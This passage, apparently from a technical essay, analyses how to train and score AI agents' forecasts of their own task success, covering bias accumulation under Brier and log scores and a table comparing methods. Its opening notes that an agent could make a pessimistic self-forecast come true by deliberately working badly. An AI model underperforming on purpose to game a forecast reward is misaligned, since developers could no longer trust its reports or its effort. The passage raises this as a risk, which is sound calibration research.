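The third condition is hard for self-forecasts to meet, because the agent works on the project between forecasts. Arun warns that forecasts are much harder to keep honest in that situation. An agent that predicted next month's forecast would be low could make the prediction come true by working badly.

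Optimism can also accumulate when each forecast is scored against the next. Suppose the model is rewarded for optimism as well as accuracy, as with the earlier confidence bonus, which added ten points to the best forecast under the Brier score. If the true chance of success is 60% and nothing new emerges during the project, the last of three forecasts will be 70%. The second will be 80%, because the model predicts the last forecast and adds ten points, and the first will be 90%. A single forecast scored directly against the outcome would be 70%. Arun notes that this bias grows linearly along the chain under the Brier score but exponentially under the log score. An error that comes only from misjudging the project would be added only once.

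Arun expects training to correct the accumulated bias, because every link produces an error that the developer can penalize. But in this example each forecast differs from the next by only ten points, even though the first is 30 points from the true chance. The correction also has to work backwards from the last forecast, since only that one is compared with the actual outcome. The chain would also pass the effect of an asymmetric penalty back to earlier forecasts. If outcome weighting lowered the last forecast to 27%, and nothing new emerged, the earlier forecasts would also score best at 27%.

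The method resembles temporal difference learning, a standard kind of reinforcement learning that adjusts each estimate of future reward towards the next estimate. Hathidara instead scored every forecast against the final outcome, which avoids the accumulation and is probably better for tasks that take hours.

### What each method needs and what can still bias it

| Method | What it needs | What can still bias it |
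|---|---|---|
| Reward for success minus the Brier score | Retraining on many tasks with known outcomes | New kinds of task; unfinished training |
| Penalties at stated thresholds | Retraining with a threshold in each prompt | A model that ignores the threshold |
| Scoring each step against the final outcome | Repeated attempts at whole tasks | Added bonuses; forecasts that barely change during the work |
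| Choice between the task and a lottery | Several questions per task; preferably a reasoning model | A preference for doing or avoiding the work |
| Separate copy | One extra session | Habits shared with the original |
| Separately trained forecaster | A record of the agent's results | New kinds of task; later changes to the agent |
| Past results in the prompt | Results from similar tasks | An unrepresentative record; a model that ignores it |
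| Recursive forecasting | Regular forecasts, a reliable final result and the model's trust | Shared optimism; the agent's influence on its own results |

The best-supported option for a developer who controls training is a reward for success minus an unweighted Brier score, with no added bonus. Most of the evidence concerns confidence in finished answers, so the developer should apply this reward to forecasts made before the work as well as after it.

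A developer who can't retrain the model has less reason to look for an unbiased question. Recalibration can correct forecasts that are too high or too low but can't fix their ranking, so the best question is the one whose answers best separate successes from failures.
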